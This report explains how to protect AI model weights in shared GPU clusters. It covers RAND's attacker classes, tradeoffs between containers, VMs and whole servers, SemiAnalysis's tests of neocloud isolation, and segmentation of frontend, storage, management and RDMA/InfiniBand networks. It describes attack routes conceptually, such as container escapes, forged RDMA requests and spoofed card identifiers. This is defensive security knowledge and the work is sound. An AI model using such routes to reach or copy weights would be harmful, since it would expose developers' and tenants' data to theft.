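# Network and Tenant Isolation for AI Clusters: Segmentation, Air Gaps and the Protection of Model Weights

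## The parts of an AI cluster and where the weights can be reached

An AI cluster is a set of servers, each with several graphics processors (GPUs), connected by fast networks so that they can train or run one large AI model. For example, a company might rent two servers with eight GPUs each from a cloud provider and load a 1-terabyte (TB) model onto them. Nearly all of that terabyte consists of weights, the numbers set during training that encode what the model can do. Other customers use the servers in the next rack, and all customers share some of the switches and management software.

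A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The same report puts the cost of running a model from weights already in hand at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The restrictions that the developer builds into its own service would not apply to the stolen copy.

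### From storage to the GPUs

The weights start out as files in a storage service, which the large cloud providers encrypt by default. This protects the weights if someone steals a drive, but not against a person or program whose account has permission to open the files, because the service decrypts them for every authorised request. A provider that holds the keys can also decrypt them. Copies kept outside the cluster are a further weakness because the cluster's protections do not cover them. Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

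Next the files cross a network to the two servers. Cloud storage services usually encrypt this traffic, but the faster file systems that many clusters use to feed their GPUs often don't unless the operator turns encryption on. If the traffic is unencrypted, anyone who controls a switch on the route can copy the weights as they pass.

When the files arrive, the server's main processor decrypts them and places them in memory, where they are normally kept in plaintext. The program that loads the model can read them, and so can anyone with administrator rights over the server's operating system. If the provider runs another layer of software beneath that operating system, as it does when it rents out virtual machines, its administrators can usually read the memory too.

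The weights then move from server memory into GPU memory. A GPU with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory holds less than a tenth of this model, so the company's software splits the model across all sixteen GPUs, which have 1,280 GB in total. Each piece stays in GPU memory while the model is in service, perhaps for weeks. The weights are normally in plaintext there, unless the company uses confidential computing, a hardware protection that prevents even the server's operator from reading data during processing. Without it, the company's programs on those GPUs can read the weights, and so can whoever administers the server and its GPU drivers.

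Because no single GPU holds the whole model, the GPUs constantly exchange data over short dedicated links inside each server and over a network between servers. This data is normally unencrypted. While the model answers questions, most of it is intermediate results, not weights. To capture the weights, an eavesdropper would have to be in place when one server passes its copy to another during loading, or during training, where common methods split the weights among the GPUs and gather the shares whenever a calculation needs them. Many clusters also let a network card read another server's GPU memory directly, without involving that server's operating system, so a badly configured network can expose the contents of GPU memory as well as the traffic.

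Encryption therefore protects the weights mainly in storage and in transit to the servers. Once the model is running, their safety depends on who can run programs on the servers, access the memory, or control the surrounding equipment.

### The equipment and software around the weights

Besides its GPUs, a GPU server contains ordinary processors and memory, and often two small computers that customers seldom see. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets operators start, monitor and repair the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Anyone who controls the BMC can restart the server with different software. The data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system, and providers use it to filter a customer's traffic where the customer's software cannot alter the filtering. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, the chip maker's guidance for operators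 of shared clusters, recommends verifying the software on every processor that runs an operating system, including BMCs and DPUs. An inventory of who can reach the weights should cover the same processors, because administrator rights over the main processor are only one way to control the server.

Clusters usually have several networks. The frontend network connects the servers to users, storage services and the internet, and it carries the model's answers out. Some operators build a separate storage network for the heavy traffic of loading models and saving training progress. The fast backend network joins the GPU servers to one another. The management network carries the operators' commands to BMCs, switches and other equipment. An intruder who enters from the internet over the frontend network first reaches the services the company has opened to its users. An intruder on the management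 network may be able to take over many servers belonging to several customers at once.

Software divides the servers further. A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares one operating system with other containers. A virtual machine (VM) imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs several VMs on one physical server and keeps them apart. NVIDIA warns that the separation between workloads inside one VM may be less robust than the separation between VMs. A customer can also rent a whole server with no hypervisor beneath its software, which is called bare metal. NVIDIA judges that this gives the best isolation on a server, at the highest cost.

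The control plane is the software, such as Kubernetes, that assigns each workload to a server and sets its permissions. An attacker who takes it over may be able to read the weights by starting a program with permission to open the weight files, without exploiting a flaw in a GPU or hypervisor. NVIDIA recommends a separate control plane for each tenant that manages its own workloads through Kubernetes.

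### Kinds of separation

A tenant is a customer or team whose workloads the operator must keep apart from those of others on the same infrastructure. The company with the 1 TB model is one tenant and its neighbours are others, but two teams in the same company can also be separate tenants. Cross-tenant access means one tenant reads, changes or controls what belongs to another.

An isolation boundary, such as the hypervisor between two VMs, is a mechanism that must fail before one party can reach another's data. Counting boundaries is only useful if they fail separately. If one administrator's password opens both the hypervisor and the switches, an intruder who steals it gets past both. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of security, with two at the third of its five levels, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth.

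Segmentation means dividing a network into parts between which only permitted traffic passes. The division can be physical, with different switches and cables on each side, or logical, with tenants sharing equipment while software or settings keep them apart. For example, one switch may carry two tenants' traffic, labelling each packet with its owner's network number and delivering it only to that owner's ports. A wrong setting can undo this separation in seconds, with no visible sign in the room. Physical separation is harder to undo by accident, but it costs more and is often less complete than it looks, because separate servers may still be managed through one network. The company in the example has both kinds of separation. Its two servers are its own, but only software and settings divide it from its neighbours on the switches and in the control plane.

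Keeping tenants apart is a different task from keeping a cluster apart from the outside world. A company with a cluster to itself may still face an intruder from the internet. If two rival teams share a cluster with no outside connection, the risk is that one team gets into the other's systems.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks, though people often use the term more loosely. For example, the design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* relies on data diodes, which pass data in only one direction but are still a connection. A true air gap is awkward for a commercial model because paying users reach it over the internet. Even RAND's highest security level exempts weights in production use from complete network isolation.

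### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The amount of separation a cluster needs depends on who is trying to get in. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 security and AI experts and compiled 38 "attack vectors", methods that could help an attacker steal weights. They fall into nine categories and range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should be able to withstand attackers in the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, kept the classes unchanged.

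| Class and level | Means for one operation | Prior advantages | Some measures for weights that the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | None | Best-effort encryption in storage; access controls and logs |
| OC2 / SL2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system; encryption in transit |
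| OC3 / SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, fewer means but access to sensitive resources | Central storage on dedicated devices; access only through interfaces that hinder copying |
| OC4 / SL4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Isolated storage; limits on output rate enforced in hardware; confidential computing |
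| OC5 / SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

Each budget covers a single operation and excludes the tools and access a state already has, so an attack by OC4 or OC5 is stronger than its budget alone would pay for.

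To match defences to attackers, the experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Each measure then went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the vector it counters. Eight vectors scored 1 for the first three classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a system built to stop criminals and insiders may have no defence against these vectors. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts and offers them as guidance, not as a complete standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

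The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but less at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less settled than those for the lower levels.

Each level means protection against a certain class of attacker, so the measures it requires also grow when that class becomes more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around mid-2026, argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If such tools become cheap, the 2024 measures for SL1 or SL2 may no longer keep out the amateurs and opportunists RAND designed them to stop.

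There are only outside estimates of where the leading AI laboratories stand on this scale. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, put most of them somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with some much lower and perhaps a few starting on SL4. She said this was her own estimate and that the laboratories did not state their level publicly. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated their security as broadly equivalent to SL3. Based on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the essay also credits the company with two steps towards SL4: the company allows only approved programs to run, and it limits outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic enforces the bandwidth limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. Neither source gives a method that readers could check. Both estimates are of developers' security, but a company that rents its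 servers also depends on its provider's security.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

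In a 2024 report, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to get there. Some of the researchers who wrote it later said in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

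## Deciding how much hardware tenants may share

How far a provider separates its tenants depends on cost as well as on the attackers it expects. An idle GPU earns nothing, and SiliconANGLE's *Multi-tenancy expands secure enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026) describes providers turning to shared use to sell that idle capacity. Google Cloud's *multitenancy overview* notes that running different tenants' programs on one server can also reduce the number of machines a cluster needs.

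The saving is largest for small tenants. A tenant that needs three GPUs but must rent an eight-GPU server pays for five it does not use. The company with the 1 TB model has much less to gain. It needs thirteen 80 GB GPUs just to hold the weights, and the other three in its two servers provide room for the data of the requests it is answering. If it keeps both servers to itself, only some of their CPUs and main memory sit idle.

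### Five degrees of separation

| Choice | What tenants still share | Cost in utilisation and delay | Strongest attackers it can plausibly resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared server | Operating system, GPU driver, firmware, networks, often the control plane | Lowest; workloads fill each other's gaps and start in seconds | OC1 |
| Virtual machines on a shared server | Hypervisor, processors, firmware, BMC, DPU, networks | Low; each VM reserves some capacity and takes longer to start | OC2 |
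| Whole servers per tenant | Switches, storage systems, management network, provider's staff | Unused GPUs stay idle; the provider must clean each server between tenants | OC3 |
| Separate cluster | Building, staff, the provider's central management systems | Spare servers, switches and storage cannot serve anyone else | OC3; OC4 only with RAND's other SL4 measures |
| Separate site | Suppliers, and any staff or remote management common to several sites | Highest; a new site can take months or years | OC4 with the same measures; OC5 unproven |

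The last column is a judgement based on RAND's attacker classes, not a measurement. It assumes that the attacker has rented capacity on the same hardware, or taken over a tenant who has, and that the provider has updated and configured everything correctly.

Containers on one server share its operating system, so a single flaw in that system, or in the software that gives containers access to GPUs, can give an attacker access to the whole server. Once such a flaw is public, an attacker in class OC2 can use it against any provider that has not patched it. Sharing an operating system also complicates updates. Red Hat, a maker of cloud software, notes that a new GPU driver reaches every tenant on the system at once, including those whose programs need the old one.

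VMs avoid this problem because each can have its own driver. The hypervisor then becomes the main boundary between tenants. NVIDIA thinks VMs suit most workloads, but it considers a server with several tenants' VMs inherently less secure than a server with one tenant. The hypervisor also has to block indirect leaks, for instance through a processor's cache, the small fast memory that two tenants may use in turn. A crime syndicate in class OC3 might find or buy an unpublished hypervisor flaw. Some providers also divide a single GPU between tenants, so the tenants share more parts.

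A tenant given whole servers does not share processors with other tenants. The provider cannot sell unused capacity on those servers to others, and before each new tenant it must wipe the memory, check the firmware of every device and erase the local drives, which delays the handover. All tenants still share the switches, storage and management network, so the OC3 rating holds only if the provider also separates tenants well on these.

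NVIDIA's documentation for its Run:ai software describes a setup for outside organisations that do not trust one another, in which each has a dedicated cluster and they share no network, computing or storage. The host organisation still manages the control plane centrally, so an intruder in its management systems might reach every cluster.

With a separate site, tenants no longer share a building, but this adds little protection if the same administrators run the site remotely with the passwords they use elsewhere. A separate site is also slow and expensive to build. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) explains that neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, must build and equip each site long before it earns anything. Special requests can add to the wait. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For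 Neoclouds* reports that a customer's design change and supplier timing delayed new capacity at the neocloud IREN from the end of 2026 to January, or possibly late February, though the design change may not have concerned isolation.

A provider that starts with too little separation may find it hard to add later. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), a post by a maker of Kubernetes software, says that the neocloud CoreWeave first gave tenants separate control planes but ran their containers on shared servers. CoreWeave later built its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team. vCluster sells a quicker way to build one, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty.

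### Rejecting any design in which one failure is enough

A customer can seldom measure how strong a provider's hypervisor or switch settings are, but it can list the failures that would let tenant A reach tenant B's weights. The rule is to reject any design in which one failure is enough. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) use nearly the same test in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, an article for SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI infrastructure. They call a design bad if a single mistake, such as an unpatched known flaw or a wrong setting, can immediately expose one tenant's data to another.

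The list should include each place where the weights are readable, from the storage service to GPU memory, along with the routes by which A could get there and the boundaries on each route. Two boundaries count as two layers of protection only if A has to break both on the same route. For example, vCluster warns that giving every tenant its own control plane does not stop a container escape on a server that two tenants share. The control plane and the container block different routes, so A needs to defeat only one of them.

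A boundary that A already controls does not count either. Someone who rents a VM has administrator rights inside it, so a container in that VM does not confine them, though it may still contain an outsider who has broken into one of their programs.

Now suppose B's 1 TB model fills all sixteen GPUs, and the provider rents the servers' idle processors to A.

If only containers separate A and B, one container escape gives A administrator rights on a server. A can then read the memory of the server's eight GPUs, which holds about 500 GB, half the model. A may also find the credentials B's software used to open the weight files, and could use them to fetch the whole terabyte from storage. This design breaks the rule because a single failure is enough to expose the weights.

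If A and B have separate VMs, A has to break the hypervisor instead. That is harder, but the hypervisor is still a single point of failure. Nanos and colleagues also count VMs as a bad design when nothing else separates tenants on a server, though a less serious one than containers. If the provider runs A's container inside a VM that A does not administer, A has to break out of both. Nanos and colleagues found that at several providers their test program could escape its container and gain administrator rights over the VM, but the VM still separated it from the physical server. They did not try to break out of the VM, so the result does not show how strong that second boundary was.

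If B has both servers to itself, A must come through something outside them:

| Failure | Is it enough alone? | Change that makes a second failure necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong permission in the storage service opens B's files to A | Yes | B encrypts the files with a key that the storage service does not hold |
| A wrong switch setting connects A's servers to B's | Yes, if B's servers trust everything on their network | B's servers block unknown traffic and authenticate every connection |
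| A flaw in a shared control plane lets A start programs with B's permissions | Yes | B gets its own control plane |
| A gains entry to the management network | Yes, if the BMCs have a default or common password | Each BMC has its own password and accepts commands only from approved machines |
| A steals the provider's administrator key | Yes, if the key opens B's servers | B removes the key and approves the provider's access case by case |

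Whole servers can therefore pass the test, but only after changes to the equipment and software around them. A customer who relied on the first column alone could pay for the most expensive option on a server and still lose the model through one wrong setting.

### Failures with a common cause

Even when every route needs two failures, one event may cause both. As an invented example, suppose each of two boundaries has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a fifth of each boundary's failures come from one event that defeats both, such as the theft of an administrator's key. The chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 500, twenty times as high. Adding a third boundary that the same key opens would hardly help, because the theft would defeat all three.

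Common causes of this kind occur in practice. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues found that a single key held by the provider gave administrator rights on every server. They also report that NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs, which filter tenants' traffic, by default trust the administrator of the server they sit in. A tenant who rents a whole server usually is that administrator, and could therefore tamper with the filter meant to confine it. The testers checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server that allowed this access. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks it.

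Shared hardware and firmware updates can also connect tenants that look separate. Red Hat notes that GPUs assigned to different tenants may still exchange data over the fast links inside a server unless the operator also divides those links. One faulty firmware update can affect every tenant on the same hardware.

For every pair of boundaries on a route, the designer should therefore check whether any single password, person, software update or setting could defeat both. If one could, the pair counts as a single boundary, and a design that seemed to satisfy the rule may fail it.

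### SemiAnalysis's tests of rented clusters

SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers and 32 clusters in depth between April and July 2026 for the third edition of ClusterMAX, its rating of GPU clouds. To assess security, it automatically compared installed software with the oldest safe versions, ran hands-on tests from a customer's account, and interviewed providers and their customers. Nanos and colleagues looked only for wrong settings and for flaws that were already public, some of them for over three years, using their own experience and commercially or freely available AI models.

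The testers' most common finding in the published list is access to information about other tenants, such as the names of their machines. The causes included open management networks, undivided frontend networks, wrong or missing security keys on InfiniBand (a type of backend network), poorly enforced storage permissions and monitoring dashboards with excessive rights. The testers also report escaping from containers and VMs and gaining administrator rights on shared servers. Badly configured Kubernetes services allowed them to read other tenants' data, including data on servers that answered requests from the public.

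At one provider, a combination of weaknesses let one tenant run programs in another's environment. The testers built a working demonstration in an afternoon using two tenants of their own, which is well within the means of an OC2 attacker. The information exposed across the tests belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency, among others.

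The bad designs they list fall into four areas:

- On servers, the provider relies on containers or VMs alone, or passes machines from one tenant to the next without rebuilding their software and firmware from scratch.
- On networks, it uses firewalls without giving each tenant a separate virtual network, leaves storage traffic undivided, sets the InfiniBand keys wrongly, or lets tenants log in to shared switches.
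- In management hardware, it lets tenants reach the BMC network or the DPUs' management ports, or leaves DPUs in the default mode that trusts the server's administrator.
- In management software, tenants share a Kubernetes control plane, dashboards draw on the provider's internal logs as well as customers' logs, or employees can open a tenant's logs without permission.

The results are good evidence that these failures occur at companies that sell GPU capacity, but they don't show how often. Nanos and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 providers had each weakness, although the article's title refers to "most" neoclouds. The providers supplied the test clusters, which may differ from those ordinary customers use, and most of the providers are unnamed. SemiAnalysis also moved from basic version checks to full security audits during testing, so the clusters may not all have received the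 same scrutiny. The company notified the providers and reports that it verified some repairs itself and accepted the provider's written confirmation of the others.

SemiAnalysis has commercial interests here as well, because it sells research and rates the companies it tests. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that no client's payment to SemiAnalysis depended on the ratings. Providers still use the ratings to win customers. CoreWeave, for example, announced its third top rating in a September 2026 press release that quotes SemiAnalysis's founder.

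A provider's high rating is also weak evidence of isolation. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists security as one of ten criteria for grading providers relative to their peers. Microsoft's Azure held Gold, the second-highest tier, although an environment that SemiAnalysis tested had an NVIDIA driver older than the safe minimum.

Two outside accounts lend the findings some support. In the worst case, the provider had misconfigured software made by vCluster, and vCluster confirms what the testers found there despite having an obvious reason to dispute it. Asianet Newsable reported that Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the data company Databricks, said only one of the neoclouds he had examined had safeguards strong enough for him to consider it for his customers. That is one buyer's opinion, but he was choosing where to put other companies' data.

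### Why frontier laboratories take whole servers

According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier laboratories rent bare metal clusters, insist that no user or machine gets access merely because of its location on the network, and generally give the provider's operators read-only access. This account comes from SemiAnalysis rather than from the laboratories' public statements, but it fits their needs. Their models fill many servers, so refusing to share servers with other tenants leaves few GPUs idle. NVIDIA notes that bare metal also greatly reduces the access the provider may have.

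Laboratories also rent from several providers at once. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda, according to IT-Online. Each provider adds its own employees, subcontractors and administrator keys. A laboratory that keeps every provider out of its operating systems depends less on how well each provider guards its keys.

The provider still owns the building and usually runs the switches, BMCs and firmware. Restricting the provider to read-only access to the operating system does not limit what it can do through a BMC. A laboratory should therefore ask who can use the BMCs, and should verify a server's software before sending it the key that decrypts the weights.

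A laboratory that rents whole servers takes over much of the provider's work. It has to update the operating system, GPU drivers and container software itself, and if it falls behind, its servers will have the same known flaws that SemiAnalysis found at providers. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* makes customers who run their own models responsible for protecting the weights, even on Google's managed service. It advises them to keep encryption keys outside the cluster, log every access to the weight files, and let only named people and programs open those files.

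Confidential computing can protect the weights from the provider, but Google Cloud warns that its version does not protect against flaws in the tenant's programs or against authorised users with access to the servers. An employee with such access, or an intruder who exploited such a flaw, could still copy the model.

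## Separating tenants on the cluster's networks

Tenant B, the company with the 1 TB model, has two whole servers to itself but shares four networks with other tenants. A mistake on any of these networks could give tenant A a path to the weights or to the machines that hold them.

| Network | What A must not reach | Main mechanism | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | B's servers and programs | A virtual network for each tenant; default-deny rules | B's machines answer A's connection attempts |
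| Storage | B's volumes; the physical storage network | A separate path for each tenant; permissions on each volume | A can list or open a volume it does not own |
| Management | BMCs, switch logins, DPU management ports | No route from any tenant's server | A gets a login prompt from a BMC or switch |
| Backend | Memory of B's servers and GPUs | InfiniBand partitions or Ethernet virtual networks; NVLink partitions | A's diagnostic tools list machines that are not A's |

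Most of these failures do not disturb B's own work, so B may never notice them.

### The frontend network

The oldest way to divide an Ethernet network is the virtual local area network (VLAN), in which the switch labels each packet with a 12-bit number that identifies the tenant's network. This allows about 4,000 VLANs, too few for a large cloud. A newer method, VXLAN, uses a 24-bit number, which allows about 16 million networks. The first switch wraps the tenant's packet and its network number inside an ordinary internet packet, then sends it across the data centre to another switch, which unwraps it. Switches use Ethernet VPN (EVPN) to share which addresses belong to which virtual network and where to find them.

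If A sends a packet to the address of B's first server, the switch looks up that address only in A's routing table, finds no entry and drops the packet. The switch or DPU must assign the network number itself, because a tenant with administrator rights on its server could write any number into its own packets. Neither VLAN nor VXLAN encrypts the traffic.

Some providers instead run one flat network, in which every machine has a path to every other, and rely on a firewall to stop forbidden connections. If one rule is missing, or one server's firewall is off, A can reach B. With separate virtual networks, a forgotten entry usually blocks a connection that should work, so someone reports it. A central firewall also can't block traffic that doesn't pass through it, and two machines on a flat network can often communicate directly through their switch. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues found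 no active firewall on the servers and had to ask the provider what else blocked connections between them.

A virtual network keeps A out, but B also has to limit traffic inside its own network. B can do this with a default-deny rule, which refuses every connection that no other rule permits. The servers that run B's model need only a few connections: requests from the gateway that receives users' questions, reads from the weight storage, and traffic between the two servers. An intruder who breaks into B's website then cannot connect directly to the model servers. The rule should cover outgoing connections too, although it does not limit how much data leaves over a permitted connection.

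In Kubernetes, programs accept connections from every other program in the cluster until someone adds a network policy. Kubernetes accepts a policy even if the cluster's network software does not enforce it, so the operator has to test the policy by trying a connection that it should block. At the provider where SemiAnalysis's testers ran programs in another tenant's environment, the cluster did not enforce default deny correctly. The Kubernetes agent that starts containers on each server was also reachable at a public internet address.

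### The storage network

Each tenant should reach storage over its own virtual network, at an address that serves only its own volumes (the sections of storage that servers use like disks). The storage system should also check that the tenant has permission to open the volume it requests. These protections cover different mistakes. If the provider accidentally connects tenant A to tenant B's storage path, the permissions still keep A out of B's volumes. If someone mistakenly gives A permission to open one of B's volumes, A still has no network path to it.

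Nanos and colleagues found poorly enforced permissions and also storage set up so that tenants could reach the underlay, the physical network that carries all the virtual ones. A tenant on the underlay is outside every virtual network and may be able to contact storage equipment directly. They do not report opening anyone's weight files through either fault.

Permissions only work if the storage system identifies the tenant reliably. Some shared file systems accept whatever user number the requesting server supplies. That may be adequate if one organisation administers every server, but a tenant with administrator rights can supply someone else's number. A provider with such tenants should identify them by a cryptographic credential or by a virtual network number they cannot change.

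### The management network

No tenant needs a route to the management network. The safest arrangement is to build this network with its own switches and cables, and to let administrators in only through a few closely guarded machines. If the provider uses a VLAN on shared switches instead, one wrong port setting could connect a tenant to every BMC in the building. BMCs should also be unable to contact one another, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot use it to reach the others.

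Tenants should also be barred from the management ports of DPUs and from logging in to frontend and backend switches, because anyone who administers a switch can remove the divisions between tenants. Network rules cannot cover a server's internal connections to its own BMC and DPU, so the provider has to lock those connections when it prepares the server.

A tenant can check the result by trying to connect to the management addresses from one of its servers. Getting a login prompt counts as a failure, even if the tenant does not know the password, because the password is then the only boundary.

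### How RDMA bypasses the operating system

When two servers communicate in the ordinary way, the receiving server's operating system examines each packet, applies its firewall rules and passes the data to the right program. This is too slow for GPUs that exchange data constantly. Backend networks therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server's network card read or write another server's memory:

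1. A program on B's first server registers a region of memory with its network card and receives a memory key, called an R_Key. The region can be in GPU memory.
2. The program gives B's second server the key and the region's address, and the two servers set up a connection.
3. The second server's card sends a request that contains the key and the address.
4. The first server's card checks the request and reads or writes the memory itself.

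The operating system is involved only in the setup. Its firewall and access controls do not apply to the requests that follow, and it does not log them. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists these unauditable accesses among the main difficulties of building secure storage on RDMA.

The network card itself checks each request by comparing the sender's address, the connection number, the packet's sequence number and the memory key with its records, as Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues explain in *NeVerMore* (2022). None of these proves who sent the request. Anyone with a valid memory key and address can read or write the memory without further authentication, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), so a leaked key or an overly large region can expose one tenant's data to another. The keys also travel inside the messages.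 In an earlier paper that proposed encryption for RDMA, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warned that an eavesdropper on the network could read and alter the traffic. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RoCE v2, the version of RDMA for Ethernet, does not directly support encryption.

According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the card's silicon checks the memory key, and even an intruder with administrator rights on the server cannot switch the check off. But the check does not stop an attacker who can forge a valid request. In the peer-reviewed study *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) impersonated other machines, inserted packets into their connections and gained unauthorised access to memory. They concluded that the existing protections were insufficient against attackers both inside the network and on the servers it connects.

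*NeVerMore* tested two kinds of attacker:

- An ordinary user shared a server and network card with the victim, without virtualisation to divide the card. This user could insert requests into the victim's connections even when IPsec, a common encryption method, protected the link. IPsec used the same encrypted channel for every user of the card, so it could not tell them apart.
- An administrator of a different server, which is the position of every bare metal tenant, could insert requests by taking over the address of one of the victim's machines. IPsec stopped this attack.

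The forgeries worked because packets do not include the sender's connection number, and because the cards let a user create a second connection to the same destination. All five card models that Taranov and colleagues tested also assigned predictable connection numbers. The researchers propose adding the sender's connection number to every packet or building authentication into the protocol, but both would require changing the InfiniBand architecture. A provider can already give tenants whole servers, so that they don't share a card, and encrypt traffic between servers where the network supports it.

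The study is also relevant to stored weights, because some storage systems give servers access to remote disks over RDMA. By inserting requests into such a connection, an ordinary user gained direct access to the disk and could manipulate its data, bypassing the file system's permissions. Plaintext weights on that disk would be at risk. If B had encrypted the file with its own key, the attacker could not read it but might still damage it. The researchers did not test the attack on model weights.

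Switches can also make some of the checks that the operating system misses. Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, which uses programmable network hardware to authenticate senders, control access and log requests without slowing transfers, but not every cluster has hardware that can run it.

Sharing a network card also lets one tenant slow another down by using up the card's small internal memory. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) demonstrated this between containers. *MTRDMA* (2026) cut the victim's performance loss from 94.5% to 0.08% by limiting the connections and memory regions each tenant could create. These attacks interrupt a service without exposing its data.

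### Partitions and keys on InfiniBand

If tenant A's packets never reach tenant B's network cards, A cannot forge requests to them. On InfiniBand, a fast network from supercomputing with built-in RDMA, partitions are meant to block those packets. A central program called the subnet manager finds every device, gives it an address and writes its partition keys (P_Keys) into the network cards and switches.

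A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 contain the partition number, and the top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. Two ports can exchange packets only if their partition numbers match and at least one is a full member, so two limited members of the same partition cannot communicate.

Every InfiniBand network also has a default partition, numbered 7FFF in hexadecimal, over which management software communicates with the servers. Its key is FFFF for full members and 7FFF for limited members, a difference of one bit. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends giving each tenant its own partition and making every server only a limited member of the default partition. B's servers can then reach each other as full members of B's partition and reach the management software through the default one. The only partition they share with A's servers is the default one, where both are limited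 members and so can't communicate with each other.

The network card and the switch it plugs into can both enforce InfiniBand partitions. Oracle, which gives tenants administrator rights on the InfiniBand servers it rents out, allows only signed firmware on its cards so that a tenant cannot install a version that skips the partition key check. The switches check the key again when a packet enters and when it leaves, which provides a second boundary if a tenant tampers with a card. This second check does not help if the provider enters the wrong partition, because the subnet manager copies the mistake to both the card and the switch.

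Partition membership also depends on a 64-bit hardware identifier in each card. Oracle found that a tenant with administrator rights could change this identifier, which *Security in InfiniBand* presents as a safeguard against impersonation. If tenant A copies the identifier of tenant B's card, the subnet manager will at best detect the duplicate and disable both cards, which disconnects B. At worst, A might enter B's partition. Oracle prevents this with a fixed list, compiled in the factory, that shows which identifier belongs at each switch port. If the wrong identifier appears at a port, the subnet manager disables only that port.

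P_Keys do not apply to the packets with which the subnet manager configures the network. Other keys protect these packets and the services around them:

| Key | What it protects | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| M_Key | The configuration of cards and switches | A tenant could act as the subnet manager and change it |
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests to the subnet administrator, a service that keeps records of the network | A tenant could change records or obtain restricted information |
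| VS_Key | NVIDIA's diagnostic tools | A tenant could use them to examine devices that belong to others |

An M_Key protects a device only if its protection level is high enough. At level 0, the device gives its key to anyone who asks for its settings. At level 2, which NVIDIA recommends, it refuses every command that lacks the key. NVIDIA also advises using a separate M_Key for each port, changing keys every 24 hours, and turning on a setting that stops tenants' cards from sending the type of packet the subnet manager sends. Oracle does all three, and locks that setting with a private key before it hands over a server.

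*Security in InfiniBand* makes clear that these keys are access tokens and do not encrypt traffic. Yet an NVIDIA post promoting preset security profiles describes tenants as "cryptographically" separated, which could mislead a customer into thinking that someone who controls a switch cannot read its traffic.

The profiles are useful. The one for bare metal clouds sets up partitions, and a "secured" version adds the other keys and limits how fast each server can send management requests. A customer should ask its provider which profile it uses. NVIDIA admits in the same post that InfiniBand's protections "remain underutilized" because engineers understand it less well than Ethernet. Oracle also found little public guidance for operators and had to work out many details with its hardware vendor.

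### Two clusters with the wrong keys

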